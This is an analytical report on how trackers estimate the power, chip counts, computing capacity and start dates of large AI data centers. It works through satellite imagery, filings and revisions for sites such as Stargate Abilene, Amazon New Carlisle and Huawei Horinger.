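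Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans to count, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. This is a serious gap, given the size of sites like New Carlisle. An analyst can use permits, generators and substations instead. Amazon also repeats its designs, so a reliable figure for one building could serve as an estimate for others that look the same. Epoch AI expects buildings without outdoor cooling to become less practical as the racks inside them use more power.

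Other companies sometimes put cooling equipment indoors too. Water-cooled chillers, for example, are usually inside a building, although the cooling towers they depend on are normally visible.

### How much can an image prove?

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main reasons were that images reveal little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power the site uses.

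The federation replied in 2026 with its studies of Colossus 1 and of Khazna's data center in Ajman, where images had contradicted the company's claims about construction. It agreed that satellite images can't show chips, but argued that they can independently confirm what a company has built, show how construction is progressing, and support broad estimates of capacity. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so its assessment of the method isn't entirely independent. Both sites were already well documented, which made the images easier to interpret.

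The two sides disagree less than it first seems, because they mostly address different questions. Heim and Pilz are still right that satellite images can't identify chip type. Two identical halls with identical cooling could hold chips from different manufacturers or generations, and nothing on the roof would show the difference.

They are mostly right about the number of chips too. The federation suggests a partial way around this. Images taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, which an analyst might use to estimate the number of rows of racks. The federation doesn't test this idea, and a count of rows still wouldn't show how many racks are full or how many chips each one holds.

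With the cooling model, satellite images can support a rough estimate of how much power a site could use. They can't show how much it is using, because an ordinary image doesn't reveal how fast the fans are turning. News reports sometimes present capacity as actual use. TechSpot, describing Epoch AI's map, wrote that Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio "draws roughly 691 megawatts", although Epoch AI's figures are for capacity.

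The size of the sites also affects whether images can track the spread of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could detect undeclared data centers under an international AI agreement. It concludes that if nobody is trying to hide the sites, satellites can reliably detect those above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

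Cooling equipment can help identify a data center in satellite images. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers. A row of towers beside such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data center needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and a 0.1 MW data center fits in a shipping container with no distinctive cooling outside.

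The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or better images might reveal smaller sites. The limit applies to recognizing any data center, whether or not it holds AI chips.

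Small sites matter more if developers can split a training run between several locations. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each would need only about 6 MW, and they think a government could probably hide all 20. AI cooling might look different from ordinary data center cooling, but they expect a government could disguise the difference fairly easily.

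Deliberate concealment is mainly a problem for treaties, however. Even if a company doesn't tell the neighbors who it is, it is unlikely to be able to hide the construction of a 1,000 MW campus in Texas from satellites.

### Has anyone switched it on?

A finished data center looks much the same from above whether it is running or empty, so Epoch AI often infers whether a building is operating from how complete it looks. It estimates that the third building at Omaha started up at the end of June 2026, partly because the May image showed little construction work remaining. In another entry, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI counted 110,000 Nvidia GPUs as operational because the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the site.

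Occasionally an ordinary satellite image gives a more direct clue that equipment is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, an entry on a data center in Alabama, notes "color artifacts" on a small number of fans at one building. The fans were probably turning. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. Epoch AI still listed the site at 0 MW, which seems reasonable because builders test fans before any computers are working.

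Drones can get much closer than satellites. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images, which record heat, to judge when a data center has started operating. Drones can also photograph equipment from the side, which helps identify the type of cooling and might have prevented the mistake at Fairwater. But somebody has to fly the drone near the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a government can refuse access to its airspace, while a satellite needs no permission.

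Thermal satellite images could in principle provide direct evidence of data center activity over wide areas. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because their chips produce so much heat. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can show investors which markets are filling their capacity fastest.

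The public evidence for this is still limited. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed "near-real-time activity" in the cooling systems and substations. The image was probably about two years old by then, because SatVu's first satellite had failed in late 2023 and its second, HotSat-2, wasn't launched until March 2026.

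The site was also a bitcoin mine. SatVu didn't name it, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms. Bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, so an analyst can't tell from a thermal image which of them is inside.

Converting the heat into megawatts would also be difficult. The temperature of a roof or chiller depends on both the weather and the load. A cooling tower releases much of its heat as water vapor, so it can look fairly cool even when the computers are under heavy load. A 3.5-meter pixel is also wider than several chiller fans.

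Thermal images should be more useful for showing which halls are on, especially if an analyst can compare images of a site from before and after it opens. But the first heat may come from load banks, which are large electric heaters that engineers often use to test a new hall's power and cooling before the servers arrive.

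## How are megawatts turned into chips and computing power?

Two data centers with the same IT power can differ several times over in how much computing they can do, because some chips get far more arithmetic out of each watt than others. Analysts therefore convert the megawatts to chips, and the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI uses three formulas:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

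Computing capacity = chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip

H100e = computing capacity ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Chip power is the manufacturer's thermal design power for one chip, which is the maximum heat the chip should give off and so roughly the maximum power it draws. Server overhead is server power divided by the power of the AI chips alone, and IT overhead is IT power divided by server power. The last formula divides by the peak number of 8-bit operations one H100 can do per second.

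Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit floating-point format, or FP8, because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use it. Companies often run finished models with 4-bit numbers instead.

### 100 megawatts, worked through

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and holds Nvidia chips of the GB200 generation, which use about 1.2 kilowatts each. Multiplying the server overhead of 1.53 by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives a combined overhead of 1.74, so each chip needs about 2.09 kilowatts of IT power and the site has room for about 48,000 chips. Each counts as 2.5 H100e, which gives the site about 121,000 H100e.

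The same 100 MW would support more H100s but less computing:

| | GB200 generation | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 1.2 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Server overhead | 1.53 | 1.82 |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| IT power per chip | 2.09 kW | 1.45 kW |
| Chips in 100 MW | 48,000 | 69,000 |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total H100e | 121,000 | 69,000 |

The H100's server overhead comes from the eight-chip server described earlier, which is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. Applying the GB200's combined overhead of 1.74 to H100s would give 82,000 chips, 19% too many. Epoch AI calculates the overhead for Nvidia servers from their data sheets but uses 1.74 for every other manufacturer.

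The formula also uses rated power. An operator who planned instead around the 8.4-kilowatt peak from the training experiment described earlier could fit about a fifth more H100s into the hall.

The invented site from the first section has 71 MW of IT power, enough for about 34,000 chips, or 86,000 H100e, based on the GB200 column.

### Reading a data sheet

Manufacturers publish their chips' peak speeds, but the listed figure can differ from the one used in estimates. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion FP8 operations per second, exactly twice the figure in Epoch AI's formula. According to a footnote on Nvidia's data sheet, the listed speed is "with sparsity", and the speed without it is half as high.

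Sparsity here means the chip skips multiplications by zero. If a model's numbers include enough zeros in a regular pattern, the chip finishes the work in half the time, and the data sheet counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs don't use this feature, so it halves the published number. When an analyst compares a new chip with the H100, using the sparse speed for both is harmless because the error cancels in the ratio, but dividing the new chip's sparse speed by the H100's ordinary speed doubles the estimate.

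Nvidia's table for the GB200 is easy to misread in this way. It lists 720 quadrillion FP8 operations per second with sparsity for a full rack of 72 GPUs, or 10 quadrillion per GPU. The usable figure, without sparsity, is 5 quadrillion per GPU, and SemiAnalysis's listing for the chip confirms this. The table also gives 720 quadrillion one row higher, as the rack's speed on 4-bit numbers without sparsity.

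"8-bit" can also refer to integers (whole numbers), and the choice between integer and floating-point speeds can matter far more than sparsity. The two published speeds are the same on the older GB200 rack. According to Nvidia, the newer GB300 rack matches the GB200's 720 quadrillion floating-point operations per second but performs only 24 quadrillion integer operations per second. An analyst who used the integer figure would underestimate a GB300 site's computing power by a factor of 30.

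A power figure can sometimes show whether a company that writes "GB200" means single GPUs or two-GPU superchips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing that describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 "GB200 processors" with 210 MW of "compute power", or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. If each processor were a superchip, each GPU would have only 0.95 kilowatts, which is less than the chip alone can use, even before counting the rest of the server. SpaceX must have been counting single GPUs.

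The filing also provides a check on the overheads. At 1.2 kilowatts a chip and a server overhead of 1.53, 110,000 chips would need 202 MW of server power, within 4% of SpaceX's figure. This supports Epoch AI's view that "compute power" means server power here, but doesn't prove it, because the formula for IT power gives 230 MW, which is also fairly close.

### Guessing the chip

SpaceX's filing is unusual. For most sites, Epoch AI has no chip count and often no official statement of the chip type, so it looks at the owner's chip purchases. It estimates each large company's purchases over time and assumes that chips start work one quarter after their sale. For a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, this gives a mix of two generations of Google's own chip, the TPU v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it gives Nvidia's B200.

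This works best for a company that buys one kind of chip at a time. If a company buys several, its purchases show the average mix across all its sites, but any one building may hold a single type. The lag is also an average, and chips can sit unused much longer if no powered building is ready for them, as Microsoft's did in late 2025.

The method can also become circular. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Musk's company owns by analyzing the company's data centers, and it estimates Amazon's chips partly in the same way. Using those totals to infer what is inside the same data centers would add no information, so Epoch AI uses only the parts of its ownership data that come from other sources.

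News reports are sometimes a better clue to the type of chip at a site than purchases are. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) covers a site at a former coal plant in New York State, where a company called AI XPV Platform owns the chips. It is hard to tell from the company's name what the chips are, but a trade publication suggested that Fluidstack, the cloud company leasing the buildings, would install Google TPUs there. Epoch AI assumes that all the chips are TPU v7s.

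In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) inferred the chips and computing power at a site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated when each building opened, looked up which chips Huawei was selling four months earlier, and concluded that the first building held mostly Ascend 910C chips with some older 910Bs, and the later ones only 910Cs. They calculated that the buildings now running hold about 105,000 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e.

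They then compared this with supply. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. The check is loose, because a site with twice as many chips would also have passed. Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, almost a fourfold range.

### How much computing 100 MW can buy

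Dividing Epoch AI's compute estimates by its power estimates shows how much depends on the chip. These figures are from October to December 2026:

| Site | Chips, as estimated | IT power | H100e | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 140,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 118,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 79,000 |
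| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 56,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Wuhu, eastern China | Huawei and Nvidia, mixed | 197 MW | 53,000 | 27,000 |

Epoch AI's latest figures for Colossus 2 are higher than the 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e given earlier, and the site has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest by power. Its computing power per megawatt has barely changed.

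A megawatt at Lake Mariner provides about five times as much computing as one at Wuhu. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* warns that headlines about power alone can be misleading for this reason. If the Z.ai site's gigawatt is all IT power and its chips perform like those at Horinger, the site would have about 480,000 H100e. At Colossus 2's rate, the same power would provide nearly 1.2 million.

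Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Lake Mariner's lead over Colossus 2 depends partly on an overhead of 1.74, which Epoch AI takes from Nvidia's servers and applies to Google's. If the true figure for Google's servers were 2.05, the two sites would be level. That is plausible, since the H100's combined overhead is 2.08.

The estimates for the two sites in Inner Mongolia also differ in computing power per megawatt, even where they assume the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) assumes only 910Cs, as Cottier and Bye do for the later buildings at Horinger. The estimate for Bayin Ulanqab is 56,000 H100e per 100 MW, compared with about 48,000 to 50,000 for those Horinger buildings. The two estimates probably use different overheads for the chip.

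A newer chip doesn't always raise the total. Huawei rates its Ascend 950 series at 1 quadrillion FP8 operations per second, or about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the older 910C. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes Ascend 950DT chips for a sixth building at Horinger, due in 2028, which adds just 37,000 H100e for 135 MW. The comparison with the 910C may understate the new chip's usefulness for training. Huawei presents FP8 support as new in the 950 series, so the 910C's rating is presumably for 8-bit integers, which are less useful for training.

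### Two revisions in a week

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) logs changes to its database. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but cut its estimate of the site's power by only 1%, from 199 to 197 MW.

Nearly all of the change came from the chips. The earlier entry listed only the 910C. The new one has about 23,000 of those, 33,000 of the older 910B, 33,000 of the new Ascend 950PR and 84,000 H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. At Huawei's published speed for the 950PR, the 910Cs and 950PRs account for about 34,000 H100e between them. That leaves 19,000 H100e for the 117,000 910Bs and H20s, or about 0.16 H100e each.

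Horinger's estimate changed on the same day for a different reason. Its estimated computing capacity fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e and its estimated power from 184 to 170 MW, so its computing per megawatt stayed almost the same. Together, the two revisions moved Horinger ahead of Wuhu. Six days later, Cottier and Bye still wrote that Wuhu was likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. On the revised figures, this holds only for projected capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 151,000 H100e for Wuhu and 141,000 for Horinger.

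A week earlier, on October 30, Epoch AI made a larger cut to its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, an Iowa campus that is under construction and not yet running. It lowered the figure from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e without listing any change in power. In June, Epoch AI had projected 3.5 million H100e for the site and expected it to become the largest in the world by computing power in November 2027.

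In its October revision, Epoch AI named Meta as the likely owner of the chips, though it labels this "speculative". It also changed the assumed chip for the first phase, which should open at the end of 2026, from Nvidia's coming Rubin generation to the current B300. Under the one-quarter lag, a building that opens in December holds chips sold around September, so B300s are the more natural guess for Meta.

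Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) now puts the first phase at 510,000 H100e on 448 MW, or 114,000 per 100 MW. The second phase, still assumed to use Rubin, has 1,741,000 H100e on 685 MW, or 254,000 per 100 MW, more than double the first phase's figure.

Replacing the first phase's Rubin chips with B300s explains about two-thirds of the cut. The old projection works out to 11.3 H100e per Rubin chip, and at that rate the replacement removes about 940,000 H100e. Epoch AI seems also to have lowered its figure for the Rubin chip's speed, since the new projection works out to 8.8 H100e per chip. Nvidia's customers hadn't yet installed Rubin at scale when Epoch AI made its first projection, and early specifications can change.

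The power estimate for Cedar Rapids is much better supported. With Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4, the first phase's 448 MW of IT power would need about 627 MW of facility power, close to the 616 MW that a QTS shell company had listed in a load request. Despite this match, the projected computing power was cut by 39%.

### Buildings that are only partly for AI

The formula for chips counts all IT power as power for AI, but a campus may also run ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI intends its compute figures to cover only AI chips, so it has to decide which buildings to leave out.

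Huawei has three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings at Horinger. Satellite images show many cooling towers on the roofs of the western and southern groups but few on the northern one. Cottier and Bye left out the northern group because modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, and the few cooling towers there couldn't remove that much heat. This is a good reason to think the northern buildings contain few AI chips, but it is weaker evidence that the other buildings contain only AI chips. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to serve a variety of users.

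Racks can also be empty. The cooling equipment on the four AI buildings, one of which hasn't opened yet, could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI lists only 216 MW for them because it multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, a district that includes other companies' data centers. If Huawei's own racks were full, the four buildings would have about 137,000 H100e instead of 104,000.

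Analysts can't use dense cooling to work out the split between AI servers and ordinary servers when the two share a hall. They need a statement from the company or have to guess. If only half of a 100 MW site ran AI, a GB200 estimate would fall from 121,000 to about 60,000 H100e.

### What peak speed leaves out

Even an exact chip count gives only an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chips could do. When a model writes text, a chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory, and it is often idle until they arrive. In training, thousands of chips also have to exchange results over a network. The H100e unit doesn't account for either limit, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same unit, warns against relying on operations per second alone.

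Memory bandwidth has roughly kept pace with peak computing speed from the H100 to the GB200. Each GPU in a GB200 rack can read 8 terabytes a second from memory, 2.4 times as much as an H100, and its peak speed is 2.5 times as high. But Nvidia advertises the rack as 4 times faster than H100s for training and 30 times faster for running very large models. These are Nvidia's projections for favorable cases, and the 30-times figure depends on using 4-bit numbers and on the fast links between the rack's 72 GPUs.

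Benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, which Nvidia cites, are somewhat better evidence. In April 2026, running one open model cost about $0.09 per million tokens (short pieces of text) on H100s and $0.02 on B200s, a 4.5-fold difference. The tests used different software and slightly different speeds per user, so the chips don't account for all of the difference. Still, counting a B200 as 2.5 H100s probably understates its advantage for this kind of work.

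H100e can either understate or overstate the useful computing power of Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips have nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and that the ratio will reach nine by 2028. When memory is the bottleneck, Huawei's chips should fall less far behind than their H100e suggests. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, which makes it harder to get close to their peak speed.

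### When the chip matters more than the megawatts

The overheads are rarely the main source of error. Replacing the GB200's combined overhead with the H100's changes an estimate by about a fifth, less than the typical error in a power figure based on cooling equipment. The chip type can matter much more, depending on which other chips are plausible.

For Colossus 2, SpaceX disclosed at least 440,000 chips in total, and multiplying by 2.5 gives the earlier estimate of 1,112,000 H100e without estimating power. It is still uncertain whether all the chips are running and how well peak speed reflects useful work. For a new American site that almost certainly holds either B200s or B300s, confusing the two makes little difference because they have the same FP8 speed and similar power needs, so the power estimate is the least reliable part of the calculation.

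Chip type is the largest source of error when the owner is unknown or buys several very different chips, or when the site will open as one chip generation replaces another. The estimate of Wuhu's computing power fell by almost half because of its chip mix. At Cedar Rapids, a Rubin delay that forced the owner to fill the second phase with B300s would cut that phase's computing power by more than half, even if QTS finished every building on time and at full power.

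## How do phased construction plans become dates?

Companies usually open a large AI campus in phases. They may be running AI models in the first building before construction of the last has begun. To estimate how much computing capacity a campus has on a given day, an analyst has to divide it into phases and give each a capacity and a start date.

### Phases and the clues that date them

A phase is often a single building. The site plan in an air permit application shows how many buildings the developer intends to build, and if they look alike, the analyst can assign each the same capacity. But some buildings have to open together. Building 1 at Microsoft's data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, looked ready before Building 2, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives both the same start date because Microsoft's design pairs them.

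The timing of some phases at Prometheus, Meta's complex in New Albany, Ohio, depends on the power supply. Meta houses many of its chips there in weatherproof tents, and each set of six tents relies on its own gas plant, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. A finished set therefore adds no operational capacity until its plant is running.

Filings and contractors' schedules give planned dates, and images show whether the work is on schedule. If Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which is the typical time it takes to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the estimated start date until it sees evidence of both.

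Analysts need sharper images to see the later clues than to see a roof. They look for missing cooling units and generators, and for trucks and building materials around the walls. Neat rows of parked cars suggest that a building has regular staff, although the cars could belong to electricians.

Infrared drone video provides better evidence. On August 31, 2026, it showed turbines with a combined rating of 138.8 MW running at one of Prometheus's gas plants, or 69% of the plant's 200 MW. The roof vents glowed on four of the plant's six tents, or 67%. Because the two percentages are so close, it is very likely that four tents were in use that day, but the video doesn't show when they started.

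Drone imagery also provided a check on a forecast for Meta's data center in Aiken, South Carolina. Epoch AI's *Meta Aiken* estimated from an image taken in early April 2026 that the two buildings needed about three more months. Drone imagery from August 7 showed fans spinning on eight of the nine groups of coolers at Building 1. The building could have started operating at any time between those dates, so the estimate was at most a month too early.

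"Operational", "live" and "delivered" have no standard meanings in company announcements. Some companies use "operational" for the day a site starts drawing power, and others for the day its computers first come online.

### The power of one building at Abilene

Crusoe's Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight buildings, and Epoch AI has six sources of information about their power capacity. Some are direct reports, while others are calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips.

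These sources give between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, or 1,112 to 1,520 MW for the eight-building campus. Epoch AI judged 147 MW per building to be the most trustworthy and consistent value, for a total of 1,176 MW.

Two other calculations give a similar figure. Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At the 2.09 kilowatts per chip calculated in the previous section, each building's chips would need about 105 MW of IT power. Multiplying by the usual peak PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW. The campus also has two substations, rated at about 200 and 1,000 MW, or 150 MW per building. The second calculation is weaker because a substation's rating is an upper limit and Abilene also has gas turbines.

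Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now lists 103 MW of IT power per building, a figure Crusoe had reported, for a total of 824 MW. Until October 28, 2026, the database listed a total of 843 MW, or about 105 MW per building. The 147 MW estimate seems to correspond to the older figure, since getting 147 MW from 103 MW would require a peak PUE of 1.43. The difference is negligible compared with the spread of more than a third among the six sources.

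### Dating Abilene's eight buildings

The evidence for the start dates is much more uneven than the evidence for the power:

| Buildings | Planned date | Start date used now | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | September 26, 2025 | Announcement and image |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | December 24, 2025 | State filing and image |
| 3–4 | March 2026 | May 23, 2026 | Estimate |
| 5–6 | Mid-2026 | September 10, 2026 | Oracle's statement |
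| 7–8 | Mid-2026 | November 1, 2026 | Estimate |

On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was "live". Epoch AI counted only Building 1. An image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars beside it, but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. A fact sheet by Oracle (2025), dated September 23, supports Epoch AI's count by describing one building as up and running. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists the whole 200 MW phase as operational in September, so the two trackers' figures differ by about 100 MW for the next three months.

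For Building 2, Epoch AI used the completion date in a Texas state filing that covered four data halls and an office. A planned date is normally weak evidence of actual progress, but Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1 in an image from January 15, 2026, so it was probably ready by about then.

Buildings 3 and 4 were harder to date. The January image showed all the power and cooling equipment in place at Building 3, and Epoch AI judged the building on track to operate three months later. By March 24, both buildings looked complete, though they had fewer cars outside than Buildings 1 and 2. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operational, with about 600 MW of facility power.

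Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was already operational at Abilene, which is about two buildings at 103 MW each. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved the start date of Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and that of Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. The April report had given the site twice its real capacity because two buildings looked finished from above.

Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reports that Oracle had also said on March 9 that two buildings were operational. The next two could still have started on April 1, but Oracle's statement was a reason to want better evidence of that than a roof and a full set of chillers.

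The new date for Buildings 3 and 4 is also a guess. Epoch AI added a month to the date of Oracle's post because the buildings had looked complete since March. That date still seems too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that, according to Crusoe, the two buildings weren't online in June, three months after the completion date in their building permits.

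Oracle's chip deliveries support the same conclusion. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That implies about 69,000 between March and May, enough for one building and part of another. The two quarters total about 200,000 chips, enough to fill four buildings. Buildings 3 and 4 couldn't both have been full on May 23 unless Oracle had delivered some of their chips before March.

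On September 10, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, representing 618 MW. This is six times 103, which confirms that Oracle was counting IT power. It is much weaker evidence that 103 MW is right, because Oracle and Crusoe are partners and could both be quoting the same design figure, which may not match what the buildings draw.

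The statement also gives only the latest possible start date for Buildings 5 and 6. They were still being fitted out on July 28, so they could have started at any time in the following six weeks. Epoch AI uses September 10 and assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready to use.

Oracle had already announced the two buildings, but Epoch AI didn't add them to its database until October 28, when it raised its estimate of Abilene's operational IT power from 421 to 618 MW. The old figure had been about a third too low for almost seven weeks. Earlier, the satellite images had led Epoch AI to make the opposite mistake and count Buildings 3 and 4 too soon.

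No company statement supports the dates for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly like Building 3 in September 2025. It assumed that Building 3 started seven months later, in April, which puts Building 8's start in early November. But Epoch AI's entry now has Building 3 starting on May 23, almost eight months after the September image. Repeating the calculation with that date gives November 18 for Building 8, and a later start for Building 3 would push that date back further.

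When November 1 arrived, the database raised Abilene's listed capacity from 618 to 824 MW. A reader who sees the site listed as operational at 824 MW could easily miss that a quarter of this capacity depends on an estimated date that was already outdated.

### New Carlisle and the five-month rule

For Amazon's New Carlisle site, where there are no cooling fans to count, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, then adjusts it for the state of the generators and other equipment:

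| Buildings | Roofs complete | Estimated start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | By January 2025 | June 23, 2025 | More than 5 months |
| 8–11 | By May 10, 2025 | December 23, 2025 | More than 7 months |
| 12–16 | By September 26, 2025 | March 23, 2026 | About 6 months |
| 17–18 | Late January 2026 (assumed) | October 19, 2026 | About 9 months |

These gaps can't be used to test the rule, because the start dates are estimates too. The date for Buildings 12–16 is partly based on how long earlier buildings took, so a mistake about the earlier buildings would carry over to that date.

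The best outside check came from the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Epoch AI found that this fits Buildings 1–7, whose combined 398 MW of IT power would provide 0.8 kilowatts per chip. If Buildings 8–11 had also been running, the same power per chip would imply nearly 800,000 chips in total. The statement is therefore good evidence that the first seven buildings were running in October and the next four mostly weren't.

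It doesn't show that the first seven buildings had started in June, four months earlier. Cleanview provides some support for that date, reporting that Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and offered the New York Times a tour. At Amazon's usual peak PUE of 1.2, Buildings 1–7 would have 478 MW of facility power, close to Cleanview's figure. Finished buildings may still lack chips, but a June start is plausible.

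The rule did badly for Buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI assumed that workers would finish the roofs in late January 2026, which gave a start date in late June. On June 3, the generators and cooling equipment around the buildings were still under construction, so Epoch AI added four months. The January assumption was probably wrong too, because an image from February 9 showed that the roofs were still unfinished. If workers finished them in early March, for example, the same calculation, including the extra four months, would give a start date in early December.

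For Buildings 19–32, Epoch AI calculates an additional 888 MW of power from an air permit filed in May 2026. It estimates the start date from the pace of Buildings 1–16, which took one year and ten months to go from early foundations to operation. Adding that time to May 2026 gives March 2028, and the database lists March 17, 2028.

Epoch AI estimates the opening date by adding 22 months to May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, which gives March 2028. The day of the month in that estimate isn't meaningful, and the starting point is doubtful because Epoch AI's June 3 entry says the same land had no foundations yet. If the June entry is right, the 22 months hadn't begun by then, and the buildings should open later than March 2028.

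The database also treats all 14 new buildings as coming online on a single day. Buildings 1–16 came online over about nine months, and if the new ones follow the same pattern, some will start well before the last is ready. The March 2028 estimate is therefore more useful as a completion date for the expansion than as a forecast that New Carlisle will stay at 1,037 MW until then.

### How the November 2025 forecasts turned out

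On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI published forecasts of the month in which each of five American data centers would pass 1,000 MW. Those forecasts were for facility power, but the main figures in its database are now for IT power. Anyone who compared the forecasts directly with the current figures would conclude that New Carlisle passed 1,000 MW only in October 2026, and that Abilene never would.

The table below converts the latest entries using a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2, and 147 MW of facility power per building for Abilene. Microsoft and Meta sites usually get 1.2, but other companies built Microsoft's Fayetteville site and part of Meta's Prometheus, so the table gives a range for each of those two sites.

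| Site | Forecast | Latest date for passing 1,000 MW | Facility power then | Error | Status of the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 1,092 MW | 2 months late | Estimate |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 1,324 MW | 4 months late | Estimate |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 | Never, at its present size | 763–890 MW when complete | Too large | Completion date is an estimate |
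| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | January–July 2027 | 1,036–1,042 MW | 8–14 months late | Still a forecast |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 | 1,176 MW | 4 months late | Estimate |

All five forecasts of when a site would reach 1,000 MW were too early. The dates in the third column are all estimates or forecasts, so the number of months of delay is uncertain, but the finding that the sites were late is much better supported. New Carlisle's next five buildings still had incomplete generators in February, the month after the site was supposed to pass 1,000 MW. In September, Oracle had delivered only six buildings at Abilene, or 882 MW of facility power. At Prometheus, the August drone video supports an estimate of 471 MW of IT power, or at most about 660 MW for the whole facility.

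The database raises a site's capacity in steps, so some sites may have passed 1,000 MW of facility power earlier than the table suggests. Colossus 2 needed 714 MW of IT power to pass that threshold, and it went from 490 to 946 MW between April and June, so it could have passed it in May. A February date would be hard to defend, because the site's facility power was still under 700 MW in early April, when it had 490 MW of IT power.

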